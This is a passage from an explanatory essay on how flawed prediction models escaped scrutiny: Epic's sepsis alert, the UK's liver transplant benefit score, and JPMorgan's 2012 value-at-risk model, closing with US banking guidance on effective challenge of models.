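Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) collected 22 studies of Epic's prediction models in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. Only three, covering 11 sites, were about the sepsis model. Their pooled AUC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), and the whole interval is below Epic's range.

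This evidence is narrower than it looks. Nine of the 11 sites come from one study of a group of hospitals, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals where sepsis was more common. The other two are both Michigan's own hospital, studied in overlapping periods, so the analysis probably counts many of the same patients twice. The analysis leaves out the 0.83 from Prisma Health. It uses the 0.62 from Kamran and colleagues, so the pooled score doesn't measure how the model performs before doctors act.

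Epic replied that the studies mostly tested its first-generation models. This is true for the sepsis model, since all three studies of it tested the original version. In its statement in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said that the current sepsis model can adapt to each hospital's data and that researchers had validated it at four health systems.

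### The second version

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it to customers in August 2022 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). The company also replaced its definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition, which requires signs of organ damage close to the time of a suspected infection. Hospitals can train the new model on their own patients.

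*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital encounters. Wong and Singh, who had worked on the critical 2021 study, also worked on this one. The team used the earlier Michigan test, measuring the AUC again with only the scores issued before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

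| Health system | AUC before sepsis criteria | AUC before clinicians' first order | Median warning before clinicians acted | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours | 20% |

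The last column uses a threshold at which the model flags 60% of sepsis cases. On the same patients, the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 when measured before patients met the sepsis criteria. The new model did better at every site, and its performance fell only slightly when the researchers excluded scores that came after clinicians' orders. This is good evidence that Epic fixed much of the problem.

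The results have some limits. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site. The alerts were also live and may have prompted some of the orders that define Sepsis-3.

Dutta and colleagues avoided that second problem by running the new model silently on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts. They report that its AUC for Sepsis-3 didn't fall when they excluded scores issued after orders for cultures or antibiotics. But they had already dated the onset of Sepsis-3 to the first culture or antibiotics, so this check could hardly have shown a difference. When they excluded scores issued after the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A separate measure of precision rose, so this exclusion may also have changed the mix of patients.

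The new label, Sepsis-3, still depends partly on doctors' actions. As researchers compute it from records, it counts an infection only if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out anyone whose sepsis went untreated, so neither the label nor the validation can show whether the model finds those patients. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* (2025), a survey of 153 clinicians, also found a mismatch between the Sepsis-3 onset time and when clinicians would start treatment.

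False alarms remain common. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new model without local training at three hospitals near Boston. The model had an AUC of 0.86 when they evaluated it by each patient's highest score. When they checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction, the AUC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

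### What the hospitals could check

Epic's own tests could not have revealed the error if they used the same billing codes and onset times as the training data. The Michigan researchers had the scores that staff would have received, the patients' later records and the time of every order, so they could check whether the warning came before a doctor acted. They also knew how departments bill and in what order doctors request tests, which gave them reasons to doubt the label.

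Epic could have done most of this itself. The model took medication orders as inputs, so the company must have had at least some of the timing data needed for a similar test. Epic's customers could read its description of how it had developed the model, unlike the outsiders who studied the health programme score. Michigan mainly contributed a different definition of success.

Researchers can miss such an error even when they use a hospital's own data. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), an earlier validation in a five-hospital system, reported that the model was moderately accurate and better than the warning score already in use there.

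Hospitals were also slow to act on the validation findings. All four health systems in the 2026 study had used the original model for alerts before switching. Michigan switched in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their first paper on the model. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

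## The UK score that decides who is offered a donor liver

Companies built the health programme score and the sepsis alert, but NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, developed the liver score. It worked with transplant doctors and took comments from patients before using the score. The score still gave low priority to young adults, and it predicted that people waiting for a transplant would live longer if they had liver cancer.

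At the end of March 2025, 584 adults were on the active waiting list, according to NICE's *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants*. Some die before a suitable liver arrives. In 2023, BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported 69 such deaths over the previous year.

Until 2018, each donor liver went to a regional transplant centre, which chose a patient according to need. On 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant introduced a national list for livers from donors who had died of brain injuries. Emergencies and certain other groups, including many children, have separate priority, and the score ranks most of the remaining adults. Doctors at the local centre still choose who gets a liver from a donor whose heart has stopped. These livers accounted for about a quarter of transplants in the national list's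 first seven and a half years, according to figures in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025).

### How the score works

The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three possible goals in its patient guide. A system based on need puts the sickest people first, so that as few as possible die waiting. A system based on utility favours those who will live longest after the operation. A system based on benefit favours those with the largest difference between how long they would live with a transplant and without one.

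In November 2013, a working group began looking for the allocation system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival after registration. A year later it recommended allocating livers by benefit, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). The public aims in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* are similar: more life-years from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the list.

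A methods paper with the same title, which NHS Blood and Transplant produced in November 2021, defines the Transplant Benefit Score as

score = *M*₂ − *M*₁

Here *M*₂ is the patient's predicted survival over the five years after a transplant from this particular donor, and *M*₁ is predicted survival over five years on the waiting list. Public explanations sometimes describe these as chances of being alive in five years, but the scores come out in days. If *S*(*t*) is the chance that a patient is still alive after *t* days, each prediction is an average number of days lived:

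*M* = ∫ *S*(*t*) d*t*, with *t* running from 0 to 1,826 days

This measure caps a patient's gain at 1,826 days, however long they would live. The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, so each liver requires a new ranking. NHS Blood and Transplant offers the liver to the patient with the highest score, then to the next patient if the first patient's doctors decline it.

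Both predictions come from the records of past patients. For *M*₁, the label was the time until a patient died on the list or became too ill to stay on it. Many patients received a transplant first, usually when their risk of dying was high. Treating them as ordinary dropouts would have made waiting look safer than it was, much as good treatment made asthma look safe in the pneumonia data. The statisticians anticipated this and used a weighting method to correct for it. The length of the forecast was a harder problem. Few people are still waiting after two years, so there is little data for the last three years of the five-year curve.

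### An invented example

Two invented patients, aged 28 and 62, have equally abnormal blood tests. Without a transplant, the 28-year-old would live for three years on average and the 62-year-old for one year. With a transplant, they would live for an average of 33 and 15 years. Their chances of survival are the same throughout the first five years after the operation, and 86% of such patients are still alive at five years.

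| Average years of life | 28-year-old | 62-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, with a transplant | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Next five years, without one | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Gain within five years | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Lifetime, with a transplant | 33 | 15 |
| Lifetime, without one | 3 | 1 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 30 | 14 |

With the five-year limit, the 62-year-old gets the liver, although the 28-year-old would gain more than twice as much over a lifetime. The limit leaves out 28 years of the younger patient's survival with a transplant and about 10 years of the older patient's, but almost none of either patient's survival without one. Within five years, survival with a transplant looks the same for both patients, so the ranking depends only on who would die sooner if left waiting.

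A moderately longer limit would still put the older patient ahead. If each patient's yearly risk of death stays constant, except that the older patient's rises after the fifth year, a ten-year limit gives gains of 5.7 years for the younger patient and 7.2 for the older. The younger patient moves ahead only when the limit reaches 16 or 17 years.

### The patients' warning

A patient group pointed this out through official channels in 2015, three years before the launch. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues reproduce its comments in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The group wrote that the limit "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients" because it counts survival over five years instead of a lifetime. It added that younger people lose more expected years of life when they die, and that a long wait damages their prospects of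 a career and a family.

The group saw this without any patient data, using only a description of the objective and its knowledge of what patients hope to get from a transplant. Patients know what it is like to live with liver disease and wait for a transplant, and that knowledge is directly relevant to judging whether an objective captures what it is meant to. They have this expertise though most of them neither practise nor study medicine, and so don't fit the usual picture of a domain expert.

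The developers set the limit at five years because that much follow-up data was readily available and longer follow-up was not. Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why the warning had no effect, but suggest that the developers may not have realised how severe the problem was. In a 2024 journal article on the scheme, the developers briefly discussed the five-year limit but did not mention that it lowers younger patients' priority.

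One of those patients was Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had joined the list in July 2021. She learned by accident that a score existed. When she asked the health service to explain it, she was repeatedly told that she wouldn't understand. She then found an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team, which showed her how the score treated younger people. In November 2023, the Financial Times published an investigation centred on her case. It reported that her liver doctors lacked basic knowledge of the score, could not override it, and had no appeals process to offer her. However, NHS Blood and Transplant's written policy refers to mechanisms for exceptional cases.

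BBC News reported that even before the score was introduced, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By 2023 the gap had grown to 156 days. These averages are suggestive, but they don't account for differences in how ill the patients were.

### Equal illness, unequal scores

In 2024, a group that included Harrison and Ian Rowe, a doctor at St James's University Hospital in Leeds, published a comparison that did allow for how ill patients were. They took the ages and blood results of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed since 2002, added representative synthetic data, and calculated each person's score. They measured severity with UKELD, a simpler formula based on blood tests. A patient normally needs a UKELD of at least 49 to join the waiting list.

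| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Predicted days alive without one | 861 | 263 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Older patients scored nearly twice as high, although they were no sicker by this measure or by two others used abroad. Almost all of the difference comes from the waiting-list prediction. The predictions for survival after a transplant differ by only 26 days, because most people in both groups live for at least five years after the operation. NHS Blood and Transplant already had evidence of this in May 2020, when its paper *National Liver Offering Scheme* listed the patient's age as a statistically significant predictor of survival on the list but not of five-year survival after a transplant.

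Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need. This weakens the case for the scheme, because its developers had argued that the main reason to prefer it to the old system was that it modelled survival after transplant.

The modelling also shows that some older people could reach a score that would probably bring an offer while their UKELD was still below 49, too low to join the list. Many younger people needed a UKELD above 60 to reach such a score. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, had told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. His claim looks slightly too strong, but younger patients did have more difficulty reaching a high score.

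The study does not establish that the waiting-list predictions are wrong. Younger people may survive longer than older people with the same blood results, in which case the score predicts five-year benefit accurately and the problem is the objective. The researchers also suspect that the waiting-list data are biased. If the biases exaggerate how long younger people can wait, the score disadvantages them through its predictions as well as its objective.

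### Why cancer appeared to lengthen life

A committee of liver doctors monitored the scheme's results after its launch and became concerned that patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a common liver cancer, were getting few offers. In November 2019, the Liver Advisory Group, which sets the allocation policy, agreed to review these patients' access to transplants. Critics later wrote that in the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer "were rarely allocated livers" by the score.

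Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) raised the matter in The Lancet in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the model predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. Longer predicted survival without a transplant means a smaller benefit from receiving one, and so a lower ranking.

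The statisticians had built separate models for patients with and without cancer. Each was a Cox model, a standard method for survival data, in which

*S*(*t* | *x*) = *S*₀(*t*)^exp(*β* · *x*)

*S*₀ is a baseline survival curve, *x* is the patient's data, and *β* is the set of weights on those data. Since each model had its own *S*₀ and *β*, changing a patient's diagnosis from non-cancer to cancer changed the whole calculation. Doctors had to run the same patients through both models to find the contradiction, because nothing looked odd in either model's weights.

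There are some likely causes in the data. The original cancer model for waiting-list survival used 660 patients, compared with 3,859 for the other model. The cancer patients mostly had livers that still worked fairly well. Their median level of bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, was 21, compared with 57 in the other group, and 4% were in hospital, compared with 17%. Weights learned from such patients may not hold for someone who has both cancer and a failing liver. NHS Blood and Transplant also found that the baseline curves changed a great deal with the registration year its statisticians chose as the reference, and that data beyond two years were especially scarce for cancer.

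Unlike the five-year limit, this failure arose because the model estimated one part of the objective badly. The objective itself was the same for everyone. Before launch, the developers had tested the score by simulating how it would have allocated livers among patients the models had not seen. They compared total deaths and total years of life, which can look good even when one group of patients does badly.

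Raj and colleagues, another group of transplant clinicians, defended how the score treats cancer patients in The Lancet. They argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, according to a reader's comment beneath the article by Narayanan and colleagues. These are reasonable grounds for giving some cancer patients lower priority, but they don't explain the anomaly. The model already gets much of the relevant information about liver stability from blood tests, and recurrence after a transplant should reduce *M*₂ instead of increasing *M*₁.

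The critics had proposed using MELD, a severity score common in other countries. The same comment cites a letter by Qu and Schmelzle, who pointed out that MELD has its own difficulties with cancer patients. Stutchfield, Attia and Rowe responded for the critics in July in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (2023).

### How the doctors corrected the cancer estimates

By then NHS Blood and Transplant had changed the estimates. The working group that reviewed them had six doctors from transplant and liver units, including Rowe, and two statisticians. Its first attempt at new estimates used newer records, with almost twice as many cancer patients. The statisticians scored everyone on the current list with both the old and new estimates, and the group compared the results with clinical opinion.

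The doctors in the group thought the more recent data had corrected the scores for cancer patients but made them worse for everyone else. NHS Blood and Transplant said the likely reason was that fewer patients without cancer had died on the waiting list in the newer records, so the model now predicted that such patients could wait longer.

The group then compared 14 simulations that replayed the allocation of livers among real candidates from April 2018 to March 2019. It removed inputs that were not statistically significant and based the predictions for new patients on data from the most recent years. It also agreed to replace the unreliable baseline curves with simulated ones based on other registries and checked for clinical relevance.

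NHS Blood and Transplant began using updated estimates on 4 October 2022. On 23 May 2023 it made a further correction, setting the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the non-cancer models. That factor had been statistically significant, but the monitoring committee and the Liver Advisory Group's core members had decided against using it after discussion.

None of this changed the five-year limit. The working group's main outcomes for the simulations were deaths and removals from the list by type of disease, the share of cancer patients who ranked top, and total years of life. They did not include a comparison by age, and the group had no patient member. Its doctors were well placed to recognise an implausible score for a cancer patient and had the authority to reject it, but they were looking for the problem that the monitoring committee had reported.

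### The case for the score

The strongest evidence in the score's favour is that fewer people died waiting. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) that deaths on the list fell significantly in the first two years and that survival after registration improved. Survival after transplant did not worsen. The Edinburgh modelling group also acknowledges that death rates on the list became equal across ages. At least some of the livers that younger patients lost therefore went to people who had been more likely to die waiting.

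The longer record is less clear. In the three years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. In the yearly groups since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. The pandemic disrupted transplants during part of this period, so the worse results may have nothing to do with the score. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the move from regional lists to a national one happened at the same time as the scheme and would have helped very sick patients in poorly served regions, so the better results may not be entirely due to the score.

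The ranking by age is also easier to defend than the lifetime figures suggest, because another liver may become available. Suppose a second liver that suits either of the invented patients arrives a year after the first. If the older patient gets the first liver, the two patients live a combined 39.5 years on average. If the younger patient gets it, the total is 39.2 years, because the older patient is more likely to die before the second liver arrives. If the second liver arrives after two years, the totals are 33.4 and 35.9 years respectively, so the younger patient should go first.

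*M*₁ is survival without any transplant, so the score does not make this calculation. The example also assumes that a transplant works equally well after a long wait. Nigel Heaton, a liver transplant surgeon, told BBC News that his younger patients deteriorate on the waiting list, which puts the success of their transplants at risk.

NHS Blood and Transplant's chief nurse, Olive McGowan, defended the scheme to the BBC by saying that it must prevent deaths on the waiting list and give livers to those most in need. This objective is coherent, but it is the first of the British Liver Trust's three goals, and the working group had chosen the third. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, said that any change favouring one group would disadvantage another. That is true while livers are scarce, but it is equally true of the original decision to stop counting at five years.

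### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant then reviewed the whole scheme and asked patients for their views. In April 2025 seven patient organisations replied jointly in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They accepted that fewer people were dying on the waiting list, but repeated the 2015 objection that the five-year limit underestimates the benefit to younger people. They argued that longer records now made it possible to give later years more weight. They also wanted independent experts to review the calculation, and asked whether the correction for cancer patients had worked.

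Their other main request was about quality of life. One patient who had a transplant at 39 described waiting more than three years and being too ill to work by the second year. The score counts every day alive equally, so longer follow-up would not capture this. The organisations conceded that comparing quality of life across different liver diseases is difficult.

The agency presented draft recommendations to charities and the public in webinars on 23 September 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response issued six days later, describes many of them. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors typically diagnose in people's twenties or thirties. The draft proposed a score based on need that would include measures of quality of life and other clinical factors as well as UKELD. It recommended against using age as an unadjusted variable. It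 also proposed an appeals process, a score calculator, and a simpler system that NHS Blood and Transplant could revise more quickly.

Ranking patients by need would replace the score's objective rather than extend its time horizon. In the Edinburgh data, severity did not differ by age, so a ranking based on UKELD alone would favour neither younger nor older patients, while a ranking by lifetime benefit would favour the young. Transplant records can show the consequences of each choice but not which one is fair. Removing age would probably also make the waiting-list predictions less accurate, since age helps predict who will die. Repairing the asthma term in the pneumonia model would have the same effect on that model's accuracy.

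PSC Support welcomed the draft but asked that, until the new system had proved fair, local doctors keep control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. Doctors had used some of these livers to help patients whom the score disadvantaged. The charity also worried about delay because, according to the draft, changes already agreed for the scheme had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

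NHS Blood and Transplant can act quickly on some kinds of error. In September 2019 an untested software change altered which patients appeared in the liver rankings, and the agency removed it after eight days. The cancer correction took almost three years from the decision to investigate. On 2 December 2026 the agency announced that children, who had ranked behind adults for adult donor hearts, would get much higher priority for them from the following week. *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (The News International, 2026) reports that doctors and families had pressed for the change.

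The liver review was complete by December 2025, when Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had helped revise the cancer estimates in the working group, and had co-written the Lancet letters and the study of how the score treats younger patients.

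## JPMorgan's 2012 risk model and the banking rule of independent challenge

The doctors who reviewed the liver score's estimates had the authority to reject a number that looked wrong. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, gave similar authority over its financial models to a team of specialists called the Model Review Group. In January 2012 the group approved a new model that roughly halved the reported risk of the bank's Chief Investment Office. A portfolio run by that office lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

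Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. The bank's own task force reported in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a 300-page report two months later. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, pointed out that the task force's opinion of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, matched the conclusions Dimon had already reached. That is a reason to be wary of its findings about blame at the top. Its account of the model is easier to believe because it embarrasses the bank.

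### What value at risk measures

Value at risk (VaR) is a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely over a set period. If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of $100 million at the 95% level, its owner expects to lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in twenty.

VaR does not show how far losses can exceed its threshold. Suppose two portfolios each lose over $100 million on 5 days out of 100. One loses $110 million on each of those days, and the other loses $110 million on four of them and $2 billion on the fifth. Both can have the same VaR.

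Value at risk (VaR) is a proxy for how much the bank could lose. Analysts usually estimate it from past price movements, so the estimate can leave out the risk that a trader holds so much of an asset that selling it would push the price down.

Unlike the hospital models, JPMorgan's model did not learn from labels. But the bank set limits on VaR, so a trading office that wanted to take more risk had a reason to prefer whichever model gave the lower VaR. The office could end up with a model chosen for keeping VaR under the limit, even if that model measured possible losses badly.

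### How the office came to change models

The Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion in deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. One trader, Bruno Iksil, took positions so large that others in the market nicknamed him the London Whale. According to the Senate report, the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

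In mid-January this growth pushed the office above its VaR limit of $95 million and the whole bank above its limit of $125 million. Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer temporarily raised the bank's limit to $140 million, until the end of the month. Staff had meanwhile told senior managers that a better model was coming and would lower the office's VaR by 44%.

The office began using the new model on 30 January. Its VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, and the breach disappeared although the traders had not reduced their positions. On 13 April the bank told investors that the office's average VaR for the first quarter had been $67 million. It went back to the old model in May and corrected the average to $129 million.

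### The spreadsheet error

The new model ran on a set of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to another by hand. After the losses, the bank found several errors in it. The most serious was in a formula for the relative change in hazard rates, which express how likely a company is to default, and in estimates of correlation. The modeller had meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new values:

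intended change = (*new* − *old*) / ((*new* + *old*) / 2)

The spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

calculated change = (*new* − *old*) / (*new* + *old*)

A rise in a hazard rate from 2.0% to 2.2% should count as a 9.5% change, but the spreadsheet calculated it as 4.8%. It halved every change, so the rates looked half as volatile as they were, and VaR was too low.

The task force could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheet, whether it affected every contract, or exactly how much it lowered VaR, and it did not attribute the whole fall from $132 million to $66 million to the error. The corrected average of $129 million came from the old model, not from a repaired version of the new one, so the difference between $67 million and $129 million includes the effect of changing the method as well as the effect of the mistake.

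### The incentive to accept a lower number

Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) presented the loss as a lesson in the dangers of Excel, though it noted that the bank only partly blamed the spreadsheet. Someone checking the formula would have found the error. But even if every formula had been correct, the office would still have had a reason to prefer a model that lowered its VaR.

The timing suggests that this reason mattered, because the new model arrived just before the temporary limit was due to expire at the end of January. In an email that month, someone in the office urged colleagues to keep up the pressure on the model reviewers. The task force found some evidence that this pressure had made the reviewers hurry, and thought it might also have made them more willing to overlook problems.

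The office also had a more innocent reason to build a new model, because bankers were preparing for new international capital rules known as Basel II.5. The traders, the modeller and the reviewers also shared the view, perhaps sincerely held, that the old model was too conservative. A 50% fall in measured risk therefore looked to them like confirmation that the new model was better. The reviewers would probably have scrutinised the model much more closely if it had doubled the office's VaR.

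An accurate VaR would mainly have kept the office over its limit, so senior managers would have had to either order the traders to cut their positions or permit them to carry on. With the new model's lower figure, they did not have to make that decision. An accurate VaR would not have predicted the $6.2 billion loss, which was about 48 times the corrected average and built up over months, whereas the VaR covered a single day.

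### What the reviewers and risk staff noticed

The Model Review Group recorded that the manual spreadsheet process was "error prone", but approved the model with a plan for the office to automate the calculation. According to the task force, the group had no basis for thinking the office could do this in time, and nobody checked whether it had.

The group also asked for only limited back-testing, which compares past VaR figures with the profits and losses that followed. Back-testing is a good way to find an error of this size. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a 95% VaR is 1.645 standard deviations from the average. When a mistake halves it, losses exceed VaR on about 21% of days instead of 5%, or roughly eight days out of forty instead of two. The held-out records in the hospital cases contained the same bias as the training data, but a back-test compares the model with money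 gained or lost, which the model does not determine.

Even this comparison depended on the traders, who estimated the value of their own positions each day. They had chosen valuations that understated their losses, and the bank later reduced its first-quarter revenue by $660 million to correct the valuations. A back-test using the original figures would have made the model look better than it was.

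The modeller had never built a VaR model and did not get the support he asked for. When the office found a mistake in the model's output, staff treated it as a one-off. The employee who ran the model reported to the modeller, which probably made it harder to raise doubts.

The office's own risk managers were in a similar situation. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the task force found that some of them did not think they were independent enough to challenge the office's practices. The office's risk committee met infrequently. The office's chief risk officer, appointed early in 2012, was still learning the job while the traders were building their positions.

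### What the other measures showed

VaR was only one of several measures that the bank calculated for the office.

| Measure | What it estimates | Reading in early 2012 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR, old model | Loss the office should exceed on one day in twenty | $132 million | Managers raised the limit, then the office replaced the model |
| VaR, new model | The same | $66 million | None, since it was within the limit |
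| Comprehensive Risk Measure | Loss the portfolio should exceed in one year in a thousand | $6.3 billion | A risk manager in the office called the results "garbage" |
| Credit Spread Widening 10% | Loss if the extra interest that borrowers pay for credit risk rises by a tenth | Over the limit on 22 March | The head of the office stopped trading the next day |

The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels between January and April, so by that measure the bank had plenty of warning.

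The $6.3 billion estimate was very close to the eventual loss, partly by luck. It was meant to be a loss the portfolio would almost never reach, so a loss of that size in the same year suggests that even this measure may have been too optimistic. Unlike VaR, however, it got the scale right. The risk manager who dismissed the estimate had the relevant expertise, but it was far from what he expected of the portfolio, and he blamed the calculation.

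One limit breach did eventually stop the trading. Metrick's (2019) *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* describes how Ina Drew, the bank's chief investment officer, ordered a halt on 23 March, immediately after learning of the breach in the table's last row. The people who had doubts about the model lacked her power to stop the trades. By then the portfolio was too large to sell without heavy losses. JPMorgan Chase described the office's judgement and its escalation of problems as poor in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a July presentation to investors.

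Regulators also missed chances to intervene. The Senate report criticises the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main federal regulator, for not following up on notices of the breaches. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had noticed risks in the office's trading much earlier. It planned examinations in 2008 and 2010, and another Federal Reserve team recommended a full examination in 2009. But the New York Fed did not discuss these risks with the OCC, according to an inspector general's report excerpted by the website beSpacific.

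### Effective challenge

US regulators had already asked banks for the kind of review that failed at JPMorgan. In April 2011, nine months before the bank changed models, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that called for "effective challenge" of models, meaning critical review by informed people who can get a model changed. The old guidance said this depended on the reviewers' "incentives, competence, and influence", as quoted in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Orrick.

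On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter document, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and restates its three conditions:

- expertise, so that reviewers can criticise the model competently
- independence, so that they can stay objective
- organisational standing, so that they can bring about changes

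The Model Review Group had expertise but did not look closely enough to find the faults. It was formally separate from the investment office but gave way somewhat when the office pressed it. It had the standing to withhold approval but instead approved the model with a requirement that nobody enforced. The risk managers inside the office knew the portfolio better but lacked independence. Nobody at JPMorgan who saw a problem had expertise, independence and standing together.

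Parts of SR 26-2 also apply to misspecified objectives. The agencies recommend that developers start by clearly stating a model's purpose. They warn that a sound model with accurate outputs can still be very risky if a bank misuses it. The health programme's cost score fits that description. The agencies also want banks to consider both a model's business use and its objectives when comparing its outputs with real outcomes.

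### What model users can contribute

The agencies also encourage developers to listen to the people who use a model. Users can supply business context and practical insight, and managers may question a model's methods when its results surprise them. This is a reasonable hope, because users often know things that developers don't, as the doctors in the pneumonia project did.

At JPMorgan, however, the users were challenging the old model, whose results restricted them, and had no similar reason to question the new one. The 2011 guidance had warned that challenges from users are "asymmetric", because people are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and that users tend to focus on whatever affects their measured performance or pay. The 2026 discussion of user input omits this warning.

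A trader can gain, at least for a while, from a risk estimate that is too low, whereas a doctor gains nothing from sending home a patient with asthma who then dies. It is therefore worth asking whether an error would hurt or help users before relying on them to find it.

### What the agencies loosened

SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act against a bank if its poor model management is unsafe or illegal. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from the old threshold of $1 billion.

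Orrick notes that the agencies now treat independence differently. SR 11-7 described in detail separate reporting lines, reviewers' pay and their explicit authority to challenge developers. The agencies now write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous it is, "rather than on organizational structure". They have also dropped detailed discussions of VaR back-testing and of how to analyse overrides, the cases in which people depart from a model's recommendation.

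Banks should still generally validate a model before first using it, but the agencies allow exceptions for an urgent business need and suggest precautions in those cases, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. An office that has broken its risk limit and is about to lose a temporary extension could easily describe its need as urgent.

The agencies' definition of a model now excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets. That exclusion probably would not have exempted JPMorgan's VaR model, which ran in Excel but applied statistical theory. It might exempt smaller calculations that feed data into such a model, where a mistake can be just as damaging.

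The guidance covers other kinds of AI model but excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The agencies explain that this technology is new and changing quickly, and they leave each bank to choose suitable controls. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The three conditions don't depend on the type of model, so AI labs could apply them to their own reviewers.

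### The argument over flexibility

Cost is part of the case for loosening the guidance. Orrick writes that banks invested heavily in regular validation cycles, documentation and organisational structures. Industry feedback and the OCC's recent comments suggested that people were applying the old text more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that it did not require community banks to validate their models every year. A bank that spends less time on minor models could examine its important ones more thoroughly. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new text as allowing room for responsible innovation.

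JPMorgan's experience gives this view some support. The bank had a separate review group and a formal approval process, and the group wrote down a real weakness and a plan to fix it. A regulator who checked only for the right committees and documents could have been satisfied, even though none of this corrected the model.

But the same case also shows why reporting lines matter. The employee who ran the model worked for its creator, and risk managers felt unable to challenge the office they were supposed to watch. Formal independence did not guarantee a good review at JPMorgan, but that is a weak argument for requiring less of it, because the least independent people also challenged the traders least.

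*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, focuses on AI. It agrees that SR 11-7 suited large language models badly and was slowing their careful use, but objects that the agencies removed the old framework without providing another. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges these systems, and the bank will have to work out an acceptable answer itself. The article adds that agents can pass errors to one another, so checking each model separately may not be enough.

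Voluntary guidance may still have force. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although the agencies called it guidance. That conclusion concerned the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, so it does not show how strictly examiners enforced SR 11-7. But it does make the freedom banks will have in practice under SR 26-2 harder to predict.

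### What validators usually find

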